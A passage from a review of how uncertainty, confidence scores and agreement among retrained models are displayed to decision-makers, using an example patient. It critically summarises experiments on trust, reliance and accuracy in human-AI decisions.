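Many people seem to check only whether the interval reaches the threshold. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people made more cautious decisions when a forecast came with a 95% interval than with a 50% interval. Suppose a patient's refits follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56 and the 50% interval from 0.35 to 0.45, so only the 95% interval includes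 the threshold of 0.5. Both intervals come from the same refits, 11% of which favour treatment.

Readers also confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between individuals. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) showed 281 people charts of social outcomes, such as household income, for different groups. Half saw confidence intervals, which show how precisely the average is known, and half saw prediction intervals, which show how much individuals vary. Those who saw confidence intervals agreed slightly more with explanations that attributed the differences to the people themselves. The review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* also cites a finding that confidence intervals can mislead more than prediction intervals.

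An interval over refits is more like a confidence interval than a prediction interval, because it describes the estimate, not the patient's outcome. If it ran from 0.44 to 0.46, it would look precise, but whether the patient fell ill would still be nearly a coin flip. A prediction interval would not help here, since the only possible outcomes are "ill" and "well".

A *quantile dotplot* replaces the hill with a few equally likely dots, stacked above a scale of predicted probabilities. With 20 dots, each stands for 5% of the refits, and the doctor can count the dots on each side of the threshold. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several experiments in which people drew better statistical conclusions from such dots than from intervals. But the dots are coarse, so if only 2% of the refits favour treatment, there may be no dot on that side, and the decision will look completely stable. Patients may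 also mistake the dots for people like themselves.

*Hypothetical outcome plots* are animations in which each frame shows one possible result. Here, each frame shows one refit's prediction as a mark on the probability scale, so viewers experience the variation instead of reading it off a static chart. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that these plots tend to help laypeople estimate the size of an effect. But someone in a hurry may see too few frames. If 30% of the refits favour treatment and the frames come in random order, a doctor who watches five frames has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no refit that favours treatment.

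According to the same review, the best chart for estimating may not be the best for deciding. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) therefore treats estimating and deciding as separate tasks when it compares quantile dotplots, density plots and probability bars.

### Charts of the inputs for one case

The individual conditional expectation curve plots the predicted probability against the value of one input, such as a patient's marker level. A horizontal line at 0.5 marks the threshold and a dot marks the patient's current level, so readers can see how the prediction changes with the marker and where it reaches the threshold. Readers can easily mistake the curve for a forecast of what would happen if a drug lowered the marker. A single thin line also makes the curve look exact. Drawing one line for each refit of the model (a *spaghetti plot*) corrects that impression, but with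 200 lines readers can't follow any one of them.

Bar charts of input effects have one bar per input, and its length shows the size of the effect. They show which inputs matter most for a prediction, but the ranking depends on the size of the change in each input. For the example patient, the marker has the longer bar if the bars show the effect of one unit, and age does if they show the effect of one standard deviation. If the axis is labelled only "importance", readers can't tell which was used. The bars also don't show where the threshold is, so a long bar does not mean that a realistic error in the input would change the decision.

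A map of the decision boundary shows two inputs at once. With age on the horizontal axis and the marker on the vertical axis, the example model's boundary is the straight line

marker = 5 − 0.0625 × age,

with "treat" above it and "do not treat" below. The patient, at age 60 and a marker of 1.0, is just below the line, which passes through 1.25 at that age. The map shows which combinations of changes would flip the decision, but the gap on the screen depends on how the designer has stretched the axes. Doubling the height of the chart makes the same patient look safer.

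Most models have more than two inputs, so the software has to reduce the data to two dimensions to draw it, as in the DeepView experiment described in the next section. The axes then have no simple meaning, and two patients who are far apart in the data can appear side by side. A patient's distance from the drawn boundary is only a rough guide to how robust the prediction is.

### Three displays of the example patient

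A display might show ten refits as dots on a scale from 0 to 1, with a vertical line at the threshold of 0.5. Seven dots are to the left of the line, from 0.31 to 0.49, and three are to the right, from 0.53 to 0.62. The doctor can see that the refits fall on both sides of the threshold but that none is far from it. The display doesn't show why the refits differ, how an error in the marker would affect the prediction, or whether all ten refits share a mistake.

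The same refits can be summarized in one sentence, such as "3 of 10 retrained models would recommend treatment." This is quick to read, but it hides how strongly the models disagree. The sentence would be the same whether those three models predicted 0.51 or 0.95. A reader may also mistake the 3 in 10 for the patient's predicted risk, which is 45%.

The counterfactual display "The decision would change if the marker were 1.25" doesn't show the refits. Suppose they differ from the original model only in the constant, −4. The decision would then change at a marker level of 0.39 under the refit that gives the patient 0.62, and at 2.00 under the one that gives 0.31. So the threshold is stated to two decimal places but depends heavily on which model the hospital happened to train. The display also leaves out age and the probability that the patient's true marker level is above 1.25.

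A designer could show the dots and the marker value together, since each gives information that the other doesn't. The sentence about three models gives the same information as the dots but is quicker to read.

### Robot faces for several models

*AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024) presents a dashboard that shows several models' predictions and how the models differ. The dashboard adapts Chernoff faces, a 1973 technique that turns numbers into facial features. Each model appears as a small robot whose features describe it. For example, the number of eyes gives the number of hidden layers, the tilt of the mouth shows how far the training images were rotated, and an inverted eye means the model was trained on images with inverted colours.

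The robots form a bar chart. The horizontal axis lists the possible answers, and each robot stands above the answer its model gives, so the height of a bar is the number of models that give that answer. The example patient would have seven robots above "do not treat" and three above "treat".

Eerlings and colleagues tried the dashboard on images of handwritten digits. All the models recognised an ordinary 3, but their answers varied when the colours were inverted. The robot whose model had seen the most inverted images stood above 1, with red cheeks to show low confidence. A user who followed that model because of its relevant training would have chosen the wrong digit. A group of models gave the right answer, and another model, which had seen hardly any inverted images, answered 8.

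This demonstration involved no users, so we do not know whether people can remember what a dozen facial features mean or interpret the faces as quickly as Eerlings and colleagues hope. They expect users to assume that the answer with the tallest bar is most likely to be correct. But a bar's height depends partly on how many models of each kind the developer trained. Adding five near-copies of one model would make its answer look better supported without adding any evidence.

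### Effects on trust and confidence

Experiments on how to draw uncertainty often measure how people feel about a prediction instead of whether they decide correctly. *Trusting AI* (Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel, 2025) analysed responses from 147 people to nine scenes from three games. For each scene, participants first saw a binary prediction, such as the one path a Pac-Man ghost was most likely to take, and chose a move. They then saw the same scene with the uncertainty added and chose again. The drawings showed uncertainty through arrow thickness in Pac-Man, colour saturation in a football penalty and transparency in Minesweeper.

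About a third of participants changed their move in more than half of the scenes. Trust rose for 48% of them. Reyes and colleagues report that it fell for the other 52%, but that 52% must include people whose trust did not change, because the median change among people with a positive attitude to AI was zero. Confidence in the chosen move rose for 44%. Trust increased more among people with a negative attitude to AI (0.39 points on a ten-point scale) than among those with a positive one (0.05).

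The study concludes that size works better than transparency, reporting average gains in trust of 1.00 and −0.02. These figures appear to be totals over each game's scenes, since they and the 0.37 for saturation add up to nine times the average change per scene. Size had four scenes and transparency only two, so the gains per scene are about 0.25 for size, 0.12 for saturation and −0.01 for transparency. Each method appeared in only one game, so the difference may be due to the game. The test statistics printed for trust and confidence are identical, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

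These results don't show whether the second move was better than the first, because Reyes and colleagues did not score the moves and the "AI" predictions, which people had invented, had no measurable calibration. No group saw the same binary prediction twice, so some participants may have changed their minds simply because they had a second chance.

In a later experiment, *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) showed people a real model's forecasts of whether a patient would develop cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease within two years. Each forecast was a small image with one coloured band per visit: green for normal, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's. In the binary version, a strip at the edge was black if uncertainty was high and empty if it was low. The continuous version kept the strip and also made the colours duller where the model was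 less certain.

In the first of two studies, 37 people, most of them graduate students, saw six forecasts in each version. The table gives their average ratings on ten-point scales.

| Rating | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, after each forecast | 7.19 | 6.22 |
| Confidence in own decision, after each forecast | 8.70 | 6.83 |
| Reliability of the AI, after all six forecasts | 4.87 | 6.92 |

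People felt more confident with the binary version while they were deciding, but afterwards they judged the AI more reliable with the continuous one. Some said the duller colours looked blurred and made the forecast vague. A single question about trust would have missed the contrast between confidence and perceived reliability, and the answer would have depended on when the researchers asked. The confidence figures need some caution, because the paper reports the same two averages, 6.83 and 8.70, for people who received less or more information about the model.

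The second study involved ten experts in neuroimaging and dementia, including neurologists and AI researchers. They too were more confident with the binary version. Their average ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, reliability and competence were between 1.6 and 2.6 for the binary version and between 7.4 and 8.4 for the continuous one. These differences are large, but each pair of averages adds to exactly 10 and has the same standard deviation. The experts probably divided ten points between the two versions, or the analysis treated one rating as the complement of the other. In either case, the figures measure which version the experts preferred, not how much they trusted either.

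The experts' trust in individual forecasts rose most with the continuous version when uncertainty was high. Reyes and colleagues call this better calibrated trust, but a good display should lower trust in forecasts that are more likely to be wrong. They did not report how often participants answered correctly in either study, so we cannot tell whether the experts trusted the right forecasts. Experts changed their answer for the same patient in 23 of 66 comparisons, although ten experts with six patients each should give only 60. One expert said "uncertainty is not a proof of validity" and wanted to see the model tested on outside data.

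### Effects on decisions near a threshold

Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments in which about 920 members of the public made decisions with money at stake. Participants played an electricity operator who had to switch off a circuit if strong wind might start a fire. A line chart showed the forecast wind speed with a 50% interval and a limit of 50 miles per hour. Some charts also showed the forecasters' confidence in the forecast, which reflected doubts that the interval did not include. A hospital might add such a confidence label to a prediction for a patient unlike those in the model's training data.

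Participants gained 5 cents for the right choice, paid 2 cents whenever they switched the circuit off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind exceeded the limit. If the wind exceeds the limit with probability q, switching off earns 5q − 2 cents on average and leaving the circuit on earns 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q cents. These are equal at q = 0.35, so it was better to leave the circuit on when the probability was 25% and to switch it off when it was 50%.

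In the first experiment, a low-confidence label made people more likely to switch off at 25%, but less likely to do so at 50% and 75%. A high-confidence label had little effect. Low confidence therefore pulled people's decisions towards the middle rather than simply making them more cautious, as if they had become less sure how to respond to the forecast.

All three shifts were in the wrong direction, judged by the experiment's payments. The outcomes followed the percentages in the charts, apparently regardless of the label, so people would have earned more by ignoring it. In real life, such a label may contain useful information, and Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much it ought to change a decision. The experiment shows that people take the label into account, but it doesn't show that this improves their decisions.

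The other two experiments compared text with colour, blur and transparency, either in small symbols below the chart or on the interval itself. Most versions affected decisions in much the same way as text. With transparent symbols or blur on the interval, however, the difference in decisions between low and high confidence was larger when the risk was below the level that justified switching off, and smaller when it was above. This pattern comes from exploratory comparisons, and the planned test found no evidence that the effect of confidence at different levels of risk depended on how the chart showed it. A "medium" level of confidence did not have a consistently different effect from "high", so a third category may add clutter without helping.

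Blur is hard to use on an interval because it makes the interval look wider. To avoid this, Fygenson and colleagues put a grey fog around the edge and made it darker when confidence was lower. Participants found the fog less intuitive than blurred symbols as a sign of uncertainty, and more suggestive of danger. They associated red, yellow and green with danger even more strongly. In a hospital, someone could therefore take a red symbol that marks an unreliable prediction to mean that the patient is at high risk, even when the predicted risk beside it is 0.05.

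## Whether showing confidence and uncertainty improves reliance

People can read a display correctly and still make no better decisions with it. To test whether the display helps, researchers usually ask each participant for an answer, show the model's advice, and ask for a final answer. They can then count how often the advice improved or worsened an answer.

### Counting reliance

The simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*:

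agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers.

This ignores whether the advice was right. In 2023 Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two measures that don't:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected when the advice was right / all wrong first answers when the advice was right,

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept when the advice was wrong / all right first answers when the advice was wrong.

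Someone with perfectly appropriate reliance would score 1 on both. The table gives invented results for 100 yes-or-no decisions, made with and without a confidence score on the screen. The model is right in 70 of them.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right, no score | Final answer right, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| wrong | right | 25 | 10 | 15 |
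| right | wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |

With the score, relative AI reliance rises from 10/25 = 0.40 to 0.60, and relative self-reliance falls from 9/15 = 0.60 to 0.40. The agreement fraction rises from 0.76 to 0.84, which looks like an improvement.

But the participants have not become any better at telling right advice from wrong. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they used to adopt it 40% of the time whether it was right or wrong, and now they adopt it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. We can measure discrimination as the difference between these two adoption rates, which is

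relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 1.

It is zero in both columns. The number of right answers still goes up, from 64 to 66, because the advice was right in 25 of the 40 contested cases. If it had been right in 15 of them, the same change in behaviour would have reduced the number of right answers by two.

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the richer display also led people to accept the advice more often. But the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice hardly changed, rising from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

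For numerical predictions, such as prices, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is then the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates $200,000, is advised $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Like the agreement fraction, this measures how much people use the advice, not whether they should.

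### Confidence scores and what people know

In an early experiment on confidence scores by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people followed the model more readily when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. One reason, according to the summary of the experiment in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), is that the outcome also depends on whether people know enough themselves to make up for the model's errors. Later work has repeatedly found the same pattern of changed reliance without a clear gain in accuracy.

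Suppose a model's scores are well calibrated and the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. The example patient's confidence score is 0.55, so a doctor who knows only the patient's age and marker level will be right 55% of the time by following such predictions and 45% of the time by overriding them. The score for a yes-or-no prediction is never below 0.5, so a low score alone never gives this doctor a reason to override the prediction.

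Suppose the doctor examines the patient and finds a sign that is three times as common in people who will fall ill as in people who will not, regardless of age and marker level. The odds of illness rise from 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 to 2.45, which is a probability of 0.71, and the doctor should treat. For a patient with a predicted probability of 0.10, the same sign would raise it only to 0.25, and the doctor should follow the model. The confidence score therefore helps the doctor judge how strong new evidence must be to change the decision.

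So confidence scores can improve decisions only if people hold information that the model lacks, or can reason better than the model from the same information. Many experiments give their participants neither. If members of the public see the same few facts as the model and have no experience of the task, they can react to every score exactly as the researchers hope and still lose accuracy, since on the cases with low scores they are replacing a poor prediction with a worse one. (It is the same break-even as for deferral.)

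### Scores that are too high or too low

People can weigh their own evidence correctly only if the confidence scores match how often the advice is right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when they don't. They asked 126 people to identify which of three cities a photograph showed. Everyone received advice that was right 70% of the time, but the scores averaged 60% for one group of 42, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

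| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Rise in accuracy from first to final answer (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Shifting the scores by ten points in either direction changed how much advice people adopted by 13 to 16 points and reduced the benefit of the advice by about 40%. The overconfident group adopted more advice than the 70% group but gained less from it, so much of the additional advice it took must have been wrong. Li and colleagues also report a "misuse rate", which rose from 28% to 41% with the inflated scores, and a "disuse rate", which rose from 73% to 83% with the deflated ones. These can't be simple shares of the wrong advice accepted and the right advice rejected, because people who accepted 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice could not have adopted 57% overall. The changes in these rates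 are therefore probably more informative than their levels.

Only 26% of the overconfident group and 29% of the underconfident group correctly described the scores as too high or too low. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a researcher relying only on the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the errors in the scores made no difference.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the confidence scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during practice on each answer and on the model's overall performance. About three quarters of the people with miscalibrated scores recognised the problem. They lost trust in the predictions as well as the scores, rather than simply adjusting the scores by ten points, although the predictions were as accurate as before. With overconfident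 scores, average trust in the predictions was 4.42, compared with 5.22 in the first experiment. People then accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. It seems better for developers to correct the scores than to warn users about them.

### Labels that match the answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported a much larger contrast in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, along with advice from a simulated system. The system was right for ten of the puzzles (50%), whereas people in a pilot study had got 26% right. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers with "calibrated" labels (95% interval 18 to 23), compared with 2 points with "miscalibrated"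 labels (0 to 4).

Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, though. They counted a label as calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and as miscalibrated if it was the other way round. A model that is well calibrated in the usual sense gets about three in ten answers wrong when its confidence is 70%. If those answers were labelled "high", the three wrong ones would count as miscalibrated here. Users who pay any attention to the labels will do better when the labels correctly indicate whether the advice is right than when they mislead, so the contrast of 20 to 2 follows largely from the definition.

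Overall, the labels were almost useless for judging whether the advice was correct. They matched its correctness in eight puzzles, contradicted it in seven, and showed medium confidence in the other five. Every group saw labels, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off without them.

It does show how strongly a label influences people. Fregosi and colleagues report over- and underreliance as odds ratios. Treating these as ordinary odds is only approximately correct, but it lets us convert them into the two measures of relative reliance.

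| Label | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Low | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

People were far more likely to accept right advice with a high label than with a low one, but they were also more likely to give up a right answer of their own. The invented table at the start of this section shows the same trade-off. With high and medium labels, people were still clearly more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. This may be because a logic puzzle is often easier to check than to solve, so someone who sees the right answer may recognise it. With a low label, people seem to have ignored the advice altogether and lost the chance to recognise a right answer. A doctor can't check a ten-year risk the way people can check a puzzle. The comparison between labels is imperfect because each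 label came with different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order.

Participants rated advice with a high label as more useful than advice with a low one (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was right made much less difference (2.21 for matching labels against 2.09 for mismatching ones).

### Correcting the scores

Developers recalibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Nizri and colleagues tested whether users respond to recalibration. In the first task, 150 people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a predicted chance of rain. In the second, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the real outcome of each. Recalibration reduced the average gap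 between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for the neural network that forecast rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for the loan predictions.

Recalibration alone made no significant difference to ratings of trust or to the correlation between the predictions and people's actions. Li and colleagues found large effects from errors of about the same size, but they used a different measure. If a display adds ten points to every probability and people become more willing to act in every case, the correlation between probabilities and actions stays the same, while the number of people who act goes up. A correlation can therefore miss the effect that Li and colleagues observed. The groups were also small, with 30 or 35 people for each version of the scores.

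Nizri and colleagues then tried a correction for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decision-making from behavioural economics, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ describes the strength of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, the value they used, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The correction applies an approximate inverse of this function, so that people will perceive the calibrated value. It displays a calibrated 0.80 as 0.94 and a calibrated 0.20 as 0.13.

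With this correction on top of recalibration, people's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with recalibration alone in both tasks. Trust ratings again did not change. But this result does not show that people made better decisions. More extreme numbers are easier to tell apart on a five-point scale, which would raise the correlation even if prospect theory were wrong. In the rain task, no action was right or wrong because the task did not specify what people would lose by cancelling. In the loan task, Nizri and colleagues do not report whether the corrected scores led to better lending.

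The corrected display is also deliberately miscalibrated, so a doctor who reads 94% and repeats it to the patient has given a false figure. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that making a system look more confident than it was could improve people's final accuracy, which again seems to conflict with Li and colleagues. The findings can both be true because exaggeration makes people adopt more advice, which helps if they had been giving good advice too little weight and hurts if much of the additional advice is wrong. A developer would have to know which applies to their users, and it may differ between patients.

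### Saying where the uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. A doctor with no further information can't do better than the model if the uncertainty is aleatoric, but if it is epistemic, a doctor who has treated many such patients may have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether people make this distinction.

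In the first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 American houses. For each house, they then saw an interval from a simulated model and could revise their estimate. The intervals ranged from 3% to 90% either side of the predicted price. Half the participants learned that the uncertainty came from the data (aleatoric) and half that it came from the model's limited knowledge (epistemic). All had passed a test on what this meant.

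People relied less on wider intervals. When someone's first estimate was outside the interval, the fitted weight of advice fell from about 0.87 for the narrowest intervals to 0.57 for the widest if the uncertainty was aleatoric, and to 0.42 if it was epistemic. One would hope for a larger fall with epistemic uncertainty, but the difference between the two slopes could easily be chance (p = 0.08). People whose first estimate was inside the interval mostly stayed close to that estimate.

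In the second experiment, another 80 participants each assessed 16 houses. One group saw only the overall interval, and the other also saw separate ratings of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.48 and 0.45. Within the second group, it fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, where participants ignored the advice completely in at least half of their answers. Reliance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of uncertainty at any level, and this time the fall was, if anything, slightly steeper for aleatoric uncertainty.

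These participants were not estate agents, and they had only four facts about each house. They had no special knowledge that could fill gaps in the model's knowledge, so they had little reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The result therefore does not show that people cannot use the distinction. A test with people who know a local market, and a model that does not, would be much more informative.

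In an exploratory comparison, people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the uncertainty broken down. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people evaluated the advice more critically. That may be right, but their analysis measured reliance, not whether the final prices were closer to the true ones. Caution was reasonable in the first experiment, at least, because the simulation placed the middle of each interval away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so advice with 80% uncertainty was off by 60%. People gained by ignoring such advice only if their own guesses were closer to the true price.

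### Showing how fragile a model is

Two experiments come closer to studying robustness, although neither had participants make a decision after seeing how robust a particular prediction was. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), participants played an entrepreneur choosing a system for recognising handwritten digits. Ninety-six saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw DeepView, a two-dimensional map on which each dot stands for an image. The map marks an image as uncertain if the model's confidence in its classification is low or if a small, deliberate change to the image could easily alter the result.

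The people with the map rated two equally accurate models and gave better ratings to the one with fewer uncertain images (2.91 against 3.51 on a six-point scale where 1 is best). Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepView helps people adjust their trust. But the preferred model also sensibly marked badly written digits as uncertain, while the other model did the opposite. When asked what decided their ratings, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 the individual examples. Those who only counted points would also have preferred a model that was wrongly certain about everything.

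Compared with the plain accuracy figures, the map did not significantly improve satisfaction (p = 0.25) or trust in the explanation (p = 0.93). Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the map significantly more, but the p-value of 0.070 is above their own threshold of 0.05. The coloured background, which gave a rough estimate for images not in the data, confused some participants. It is also the part of such a map that users are least able to check.

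In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used words to tell some participants about fragility. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom to evaluate a model's predictions about skin lesions. For each of 15 images, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score that indicated how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the most important pixels, then rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy. Before the task, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

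Only this last group differed from the group without examples in how closely trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, and only on three of Ventura and colleagues' six performance measures. A general trust questionnaire showed no reliable effect once they adjusted for how trusting people were at the start. This is about as much as we could expect from a general warning, because it applies equally to all 15 images. It can raise or lower overall trust, but it can't help people tell which predictions to doubt. Telling people that a particular prediction changes when the image is rotated would be a different intervention.

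Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and performance, and the introduction about 3%. Part of that 31% arises because the sets contained different numbers of wrong predictions, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everybody had answered 70% for every case. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Trust did not become better matched to performance over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

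### Hospital staff and forecasts

Nearly all these participants were members of the public. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested uncertainty displays with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants and four of them nurses. Each person tried three versions of a prototype that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent. The first showed a forecast without uncertainty, the second added a shaded 95% interval, and the third also had a button that showed how last month's forecasts had turned out.

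| | Forecast only | With interval | With interval and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Naming the days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Naming the days when forecast care needs are least uncertain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Naming the days when forecast absences are most uncertain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The last three rows are F1 scores, which here fall below 1 when people miss a day or name a wrong one. The interval significantly lowered people's confidence in their decisions. Adding the past results may have restored some of that confidence, but the differences could be due to chance.

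Most participants could not read the interval, so it is hard to see their fall in confidence as a healthy correction to overconfidence. They did badly when asked on which days the forecast was most or least certain, even though a button on the screen explained that a wider area meant more uncertainty. People in the dementia experiment of Reyes and colleagues also felt less sure of their decisions with the more detailed display.

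The interval did not significantly change how well people answered the other questions. But those questions only required reading the screen, and an overview already highlighted the days that needed action, so scores were close to the maximum without any interval. Nobody had to decide whether to call in an extra nurse based on an uncertain forecast, a decision an interval might improve or worsen. The researchers also drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so a planner could not have learned from them how reliable the real forecasts were.

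In a separate task, participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan. They accepted an average of 4.44 without explanations and 4.50 when each suggestion came with a short reason. Those who were more confident in their decisions tended to accept fewer suggestions, perhaps because they had information about their wards that the system lacked. The study did not establish which suggestions were good, so we can't tell whether these participants were right to decline.

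### Why the results seem to conflict

In the table, a dash means that the study did not report the outcome in a usable form.

| Study | Participants | Trust or confidence | Use of advice | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | lay | rose with the score | rose with the score | – | no significant gain |
| Li and colleagues | 252, no expertise needed | no difference without a warning, lower with one | rose with the score | worse with inflated scores | best with accurate scores |
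| Fregosi and colleagues | 184, lay | – | higher with high labels | almost none with low labels | +20 points if the label matched, +2 if not |
| Nizri and colleagues | 325, lay | no change | no change from calibration alone | – | – |
| Holstein and colleagues | 160, lay | – | fell with uncertainty, whatever its source | – | – |
| Newen and colleagues | 196, mostly lay | no gain over accuracy figures | – | – | – |
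| Ventura and colleagues | 418, lay | small and inconsistent | – | – | – |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | 16 hospital staff | confidence fell, trust unchanged | – | – | no change in reading tasks |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare studies that measured the same outcome. People's ratings of trust in a system as a whole barely change with what a display shows about individual predictions. In the first experiment of Li and colleagues, these ratings stayed flat while behaviour changed a great deal. Across studies, people are more likely to follow predictions that look certain than those that look uncertain. The two studies that measured the change in accuracy from people's first answer to their final one both found a smaller gain when the display misstated how certain the prediction was.

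Neither of them compared accurate scores with no scores, which is the comparison a hospital needs when choosing a display. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did, and found no significant improvement. However, Holstein and colleagues cite three experiments by Marusich and colleagues in which information about uncertainty improved performance. These results would fit the explanation above if participants could add something of their own, but one would have to check each experiment for this.

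We can't tell from the table whether experts respond differently from the public. The only study with professionals was the smallest, used a different kind of prediction and did not measure reliance on the forecasts. The comparison between experts and the public matters most because experts are the people most likely to have relevant information that the model lacks.

### From confidence to stability, robustness and sensitivity

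Doctors will probably follow a prediction less often when it is labelled "unstable", as people did when shown low confidence or wide intervals. Whether this helps depends on the same two conditions: the flagged predictions must be wrong more often, and the doctor must have something better to use instead. If a display wrongly labels predictions fragile, doctors are likely to reject good advice, as people did with the deflated scores.

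A calibrated confidence score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such predictions are right, but agreement among nine of ten retrained models does not. Developers cannot recalibrate the share of models that agree without turning it into a confidence score. Participants in the city experiment mostly took the confidence scores at face value, even when they were off by ten points. Doctors would very likely sometimes mistake agreement between models, or a large distance from the threshold, for a probability of being right. This would increase overreliance when a prediction is stable but wrong.

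The experiments also did not let participants repeat a measurement or order another test, which are the actions these metrics are best suited to inform. Participants could only accept, reject or adjust the advice. Measuring only agreement and overrides would miss the benefit of gathering more information.

Unlike a confidence score, a sensitivity display also lets a doctor see how information the model lacks would change its prediction. Suppose the doctor knows that the example patient's blood sample stood too long before analysis and that the measured marker level is probably 0.3 too low. The confidence score of 0.55 doesn't show how correcting the level would change the prediction, but the patient's curve for the marker does. At the corrected level of 1.3, the probability is 0.51, just above the threshold. None of these experiments tested whether people would use a sensitivity display in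 this way.

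## Whether showing agreement between models improves reliance

A doctor who reads "3 of 10 retrained models would recommend treatment" must decide how much weight to give the agreement among the other seven. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiments that show people a retraining metric, such as the flip rate, and then measure their decisions. The search did not cover displays of robustness or sensitivity. The survey *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) told participants about two models that matched experts' judgements equally often but disagreed with each other. It asked participants how such disagreements should be settled, but not what they would decide about a case themselves.

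The closest behavioural evidence comes from experiments that show people answers from several advisers, or from several parts of one system. Like a doctor looking at refits, participants can see how many outputs agree but not which are right. The comparison is imperfect because refits share a method and most or all of their training data. Advisers built by different developers may have less in common, so their agreement can be stronger evidence. Most of the experiments also showed an explanation from each adviser, while a flip rate comes without explanations.

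### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so a unanimous answer is right 0.512/0.520 = 98.5% of the time. If the models always answer alike, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time, although the user sees three matching answers in both cases.

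Even moderate dependence between the models removes most of the benefit. If the models give the same answer in a random half of the cases and answer independently in the other half, a unanimous answer is right 86% of the time.

Retrained models can agree on almost every case, as did the X-ray networks of Lockfisch and colleagues, which shared most of their errors. Two of those networks disagreed on 2.7% of images, but would have disagreed on at least 27% if their errors had been independent.

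Using different data and methods would not make the models' errors fully independent either, because the inputs they share do not fully determine the outcome. If the example patient falls ill, all accurate models based on age and marker level will be wrong.

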